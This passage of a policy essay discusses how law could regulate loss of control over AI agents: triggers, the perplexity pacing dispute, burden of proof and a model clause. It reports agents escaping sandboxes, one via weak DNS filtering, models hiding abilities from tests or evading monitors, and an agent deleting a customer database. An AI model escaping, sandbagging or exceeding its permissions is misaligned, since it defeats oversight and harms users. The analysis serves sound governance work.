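The proposer might describe loss of control over an AI agent in four steps. The agent does something its operator did not intend, gets past the barriers around it, finds computing power or money to keep running elsewhere, and survives its developer's attempts to stop it. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and get past barriers. The evidence that they could keep themselves running comes mainly from laboratory tests, and no agent is known to have outlasted a serious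 effort to shut it down.

Sceptics can fairly reply that long chains are less likely than they sound, since four independent steps with an even chance each would all happen only about 6% of the time. But these steps are probably not independent, because a model skilled enough to break out of a test environment is probably also good at finding a server to run on. The chance of all of them happening could be higher than the product of their separate chances, but nobody can calculate it.

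A legislator can avoid much of this argument by basing each duty on the step with the best evidence. Agents have already escaped, so a duty to isolate them during tests would be sensible even if no agent ever survived a shutdown attempt. The case for a worldwide halt to AI development depends on every step, including the weakest.

Somebody also has to judge whether a mechanism is credible. Developers know most about their models but have an interest in the answer. The EU AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. This is better than relying on developers, as long as the panel can see the evidence. In *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism statement, 16 November 2026), the EU's science and ethics advisers recommend that Europe improve its ability to evaluate AI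 systems independently of the companies that build them. As in *Pfizer*, scientists could then advise on the danger, with any minority view on record, and an accountable authority could decide whether it justifies a duty.

### Which trigger should a law use?

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large models, before anyone has trained them | Small specialised models, and abilities that come from later training | Stay just below the threshold, or train a small model on a large one's outputs |
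| Tested capability | Models that can do a specific dangerous thing | Abilities that nobody tests for or that the model hides | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to fail the test |
| Forecast | Dangers that are months away, while there is time to prepare | Sudden jumps in ability | Choose convenient assumptions |
| Incident or near miss | Failures that nobody predicted | A disaster that comes without warning | Avoid looking, or define incidents narrowly |

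Companies know their training compute early, but a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. The EU code's drafters warned that it would catch more and more ordinary models. It can also start to miss dangerous ones, because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, as Epoch AI explains. If software became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in two years, far below California's threshold.

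Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws of this kind are based on the assumption that more advanced AI comes from larger-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. On many tests, using a hundred times as much computation for this reasoning raises the score from about 20% to 80%. A compute threshold is still a reasonable trigger for registration and testing, but too crude for a ban.

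Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how scores on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Scores cannot rise much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a law with a trigger set at 95% would never have applied to anyone. Other tests measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability.

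Tests also miss failures that appear only in long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model, built for long-running tasks, that had been through the company's usual tests but failed in new ways when staff used it. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. A regulator can reduce these problems by replacing old tests, keeping some questions secret and letting outsiders run the tests, though this costs more than relying on a company's own results.

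Forecasts are most useful for a duty to prepare, such as the EU code's requirement to estimate when a model will reach the next risk tier. A company normally faces no consequences for a wrong forecast. Regulators could publish each company's past forecasts alongside the actual outcomes, and stop relying on forecasts from any company whose models had repeatedly developed dangerous abilities sooner than it predicted.

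OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 is the clearest case of a near miss acting as a trigger. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that an agent in a closed test environment exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but it stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and using them with tools. It also abandoned the training run involved, although that run already penalised escapes of this kind. ChatGPT stayed available to the public.

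An incident can trigger a duty only if somebody notices it. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three escapes. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Without that review, Anthropic would have appeared to have had no escapes. A law should therefore require monitoring as well as reporting, and should not punish companies simply for reporting. Companies that sign the European Commission's code of practice recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

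Letting any one of several triggers impose a duty catches more dangerous models but also causes more false alarms. Suppose each of three triggers misses a fifth of dangerous models and wrongly flags a tenth of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, together they will miss fewer than one dangerous model in 100 but flag 27% of harmless ones. That false alarm rate is tolerable if the duty is only to register, but it is far too high for a ban, so a ban should require at least two triggers. The errors may not be independent, however, since a model that hides its abilities from testers may also hide its actions from monitors.

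### The dispute over perplexity

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a different trigger in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the post, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh, because a movable limit may still be strict if someone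 other than the company decides when to move it, although the proposal does not assign that decision to anyone.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity. A model reads text that it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

**loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)**

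**perplexity = e^loss**

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to one in six, perplexity falls to 6, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to go below certain perplexity levels until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

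This measure has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and unlike a compute threshold, it reflects better software as well as more chips. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than compute for that reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks. The main one is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, and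 that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A company could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make a model act against people's intentions. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A badly chosen safety limit could therefore push developers towards the riskier method.

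Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the perplexity measure. Someone could surely build an extremely capable model that predicted ordinary text badly because it never used the letter Z. But they consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because perplexity is a definite number. They support limiting it as one part of a larger system.

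Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. A regulator could partly solve this by measuring every model's loss per character on the same secret text. That would not solve the problem with reinforcement learning or show what a model can do at a given score. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

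Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but they require the kinds of tests that stop being informative over time or miss things. Perplexity seems most useful as an early warning that obliges a company to run such tests. Each company would benefit from a measure that stops its rivals first, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should choose the measure for the industry.

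### How heavy should the duty be?

In its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism supports letting lower-risk applications progress faster but wants stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. However, reversing a deployment may not undo the damage it has caused. A hospital can switch off a faulty AI agent in a minute, but that does not help a patient who has already received the wrong dose. The regulator should therefore ask both how quickly the developer could withdraw the system and what damage would remain.

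The ladder below is one way to apply this. Lighter duties need little evidence, and heavier ones need more unless the damage would be irreversible.

| Duty | Evidence needed if people could repair the damage | Evidence needed if they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and incident reports | The model exceeds a compute threshold | The same |
| Tests before release | A credible mechanism for serious harm | The same |
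| Safety case with outside review | Tests show a dangerous ability | A forecast puts the ability within a year |
| Staged release | Tests show the ability and gaps in the safeguards | The developer cannot rule out the ability |
| Temporary pause | Repeated incidents outside the laboratory | One near miss, or a test in which the safeguards fail |
| Prohibition | Serious harm that no safeguard has reduced | Strong test evidence of the ability, and no adequate safeguard |

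A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The developer of an AI agent might argue that the agent cannot escape its test environment, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff could then stop the agent in time. The developer would need test results to support each claim.

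A safety case suits new technology because the people who know the system best have to explain why it is safe. But it can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Reviewers of an AI safety case should therefore look for its flaws and have enough access to the model to find them.

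A staged release is a heavier duty because the public waits for some of the benefits while people learn about the hazard. Regulators should treat publishing the model weights as the last stage of the release.

A pause can be light or extremely heavy, depending on its length and scope. OpenAI paused some work in August 2026. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might be capable of the most serious class of cyberattack in the company's safety policy.

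Preliminary evidence was enough to justify a pause that OpenAI could end at any time, but it would have been much too weak to justify a permanent ban. OpenAI used the time to isolate its test systems better and expand its monitoring. These changes did not prevent the escape in September, but they may have helped the company notice it quickly. The weakness of both pauses is that OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

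### Who should bear the burden of proof?

The burden of proof determines both who must produce evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive, and a law can separate the two. Developers should usually have to produce the evidence, since they control access to unreleased models. Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive should depend on how heavy the measure is.

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose caution when faced with this kind of doubt in 2025. In May, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model gave people substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included filters against requests for such help and better protection against theft of the model's weights. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks,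 as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

This was strong precaution, because a lack of proof counted against the developer, but the consequences were mild. Both products went on sale, and most users had little reason to notice the filters. The same rule would work badly with a heavier consequence, because companies can rule out fewer dangers as models improve. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was assuming that new models in general could pose a high risk. A safeguard required for every new model is a normal business expense, but a ban with the same trigger would stop development until someone proved that the danger was absent.

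OpenAI applies a similar presumption to individual training jobs. If its monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes sense because an unnecessary pause wastes some hours of computing, while an escaped agent could attack another company.

Both companies have since changed their policies. In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had required the ASL-3 decision. The company dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, reasoning that this would achieve little if competitors carried on. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its commitment to developing AI safely unchanged and believed its guardrails prevented the behaviour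 that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But 北京商报 reports that Anthropic also paused non-essential training after its own escapes and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

OpenAI has extended its policy to more of its internal work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses the definitions in Californian and EU law and covers some internal use of models that might get around oversight. In August, OpenAI began rewriting its main safety policy, most of which dated from 2023. In September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at its tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use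 by staff and one before release.

These decisions show that companies sometimes take costly precautions when no law requires them to, but they can also abandon their promises, which is a good reason to put the minimum duties in a statute. The statute could resolve doubts against the developer when the consequence is more testing or a stronger safeguard. For a temporary pause, the authority could present specific evidence that something has gone wrong, and the developer would then have to answer it. For a prohibition, the authority should have to prove its case.

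### When should a duty end?

A precautionary duty exists because evidence is missing, so it should change when the evidence arrives. A review clause requires the authority to reconsider the rule on a fixed date, but the rule continues if nobody acts. An expiry clause ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. This choice matters because busy or divided legislatures often do nothing. Congress let the US ban on assault weapons expire in 2004 after ten years, although researchers had not settled whether it worked.

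Expiry clauses suit heavy duties, because the government should have to keep justifying them. Light duties that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, should continue by default, because the next review will need that evidence. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the European Commission's code suggested regular updates, for example every two years, and emergency changes only in very rare cases. Two years is a long time for a numerical threshold in AI, so a regulator should be able to change the numbers sooner.

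A law can also specify in advance what evidence would relax a duty. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that an agent escapes in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer would therefore need about 30,000 runs without an escape. The runs must be hard for the model to tell from real use, and the developer would need new ones after a major change to the model. Anthropic's three escapes in 141,000 runs are a rate of about one in 47,000, but the test environments had mistakes in their network isolation, so this rate is little guide to other settings.

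### A model clause for loss of control

The following draft combines these choices for autonomous agents. Its numbers are starting points that a legislature would have to adjust.

1. This clause applies to AI agents that can run code, spend money or change data without a person approving each step. It applies from the first test in which an agent has any of these powers.
2. An agent escapes if it gets around a technical barrier and reaches a computer, network or account that its developer or the owner of that system has not allowed it to use. Loss of control means an escape that the developer cannot end within one hour of discovering it.
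3. Every developer must monitor its agents, keep logs for six months, be able to stop any agent it runs, and report each escape to the authority within 72 hours, even if it caused no damage. A report is not an admission of fault.
4. A developer must run the authority's escape tests before release if training the underlying model took more than 10^25 operations, or if any agent built on that model has escaped.
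5. If an agent succeeds in more than 5% of these tests, or the developer cannot show that they drew out its full abilities, the developer must submit a safety case and release the agent in stages. It may begin after 30 days unless the authority objects in writing. Publishing the model's weights counts as the last stage.
6. The authority may order a pause of up to 30 days, during development or after release, if it has specific evidence that an agent's safeguards have failed and explains why a milder measure would not be enough. It may extend the pause once, with the published agreement of an independent scientific panel. The developer may appeal to a court at once.
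7. The authority may prohibit an agent only if it proves that the agent could cause severe and irreversible loss of control and that no available safeguard is adequate.
8. A company that builds an agent on another company's model may rely on that company's tests, unless it has weakened the safeguards or given the agent new powers. The authority must provide its tests free of charge and pay for outside reviews of safety cases from companies with annual revenue below €50 million.
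9. The authority must review the numbers in this clause every year. Paragraphs 4 to 7 expire after three years unless the legislature renews them, and the authority must publish the evidence for and against renewal six months earlier.

Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on RubyGems within three days, even though it happened during a test. It would also have had to report September's escape to a public chatbot, although the escape did no known damage. The Replit agent that deleted a customer's database would not count as an escape, because it had permission to change that database, and a claim for damages is a better remedy in that case.

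The clause mostly relies on facts that people can check in a log, such as whether an agent reached a particular server and when staff stopped it, because critics might object that "loss of control" is too vague for a legal duty. The owner's permission matters because a developer could otherwise allow its agent to use the whole internet and never have an escape to report. But agents often encounter login pages and paywalls, so the authority could receive thousands of trivial reports. It could publish examples, as the Commission has done for hiring tools, and accept a monthly summary of minor breaches. "Severe" and "adequate" would still be open to argument, but they appear only in the paragraph on prohibition, where the authority has to prove its case anyway.

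Cost is harder to assess. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. At the same rate, a company that spends €50,000 a year on running agents would pay another €10,000 for monitoring. Simple agents probably need simpler monitoring than OpenAI's strongest models, so this figure may be too high. Safety cases and delays could cost a large developer much more. If they came to €20 million a year, and a serious loss of control would do €5 billion of damage, the duties would cover their cost if they lowered the yearly chance of such a loss by at least 0.4 percentage points. Nobody knows whether they would, so the clause reserves its expensive duties for agents that have done badly in tests, or whose developers cannot show that the tests were good enough, and makes those duties expire.

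The clause might also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over many products. OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that careful ones do not fall behind, but a smaller competitor may suspect that OpenAI wants rules it has already paid to follow. Free tests, paid reviews and the right to rely on another company's results would reduce the disadvantage. The EU's code also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. Exempting them completely would be a mistake, because an agent that twelve people build on a downloaded model can also break into someone else's computers. The 30-day wait would still hurt a start-up with one product and little cash. The authority could review small companies' safety cases first, but if it had as few evaluators as the AI Office, other developers would wait longer.
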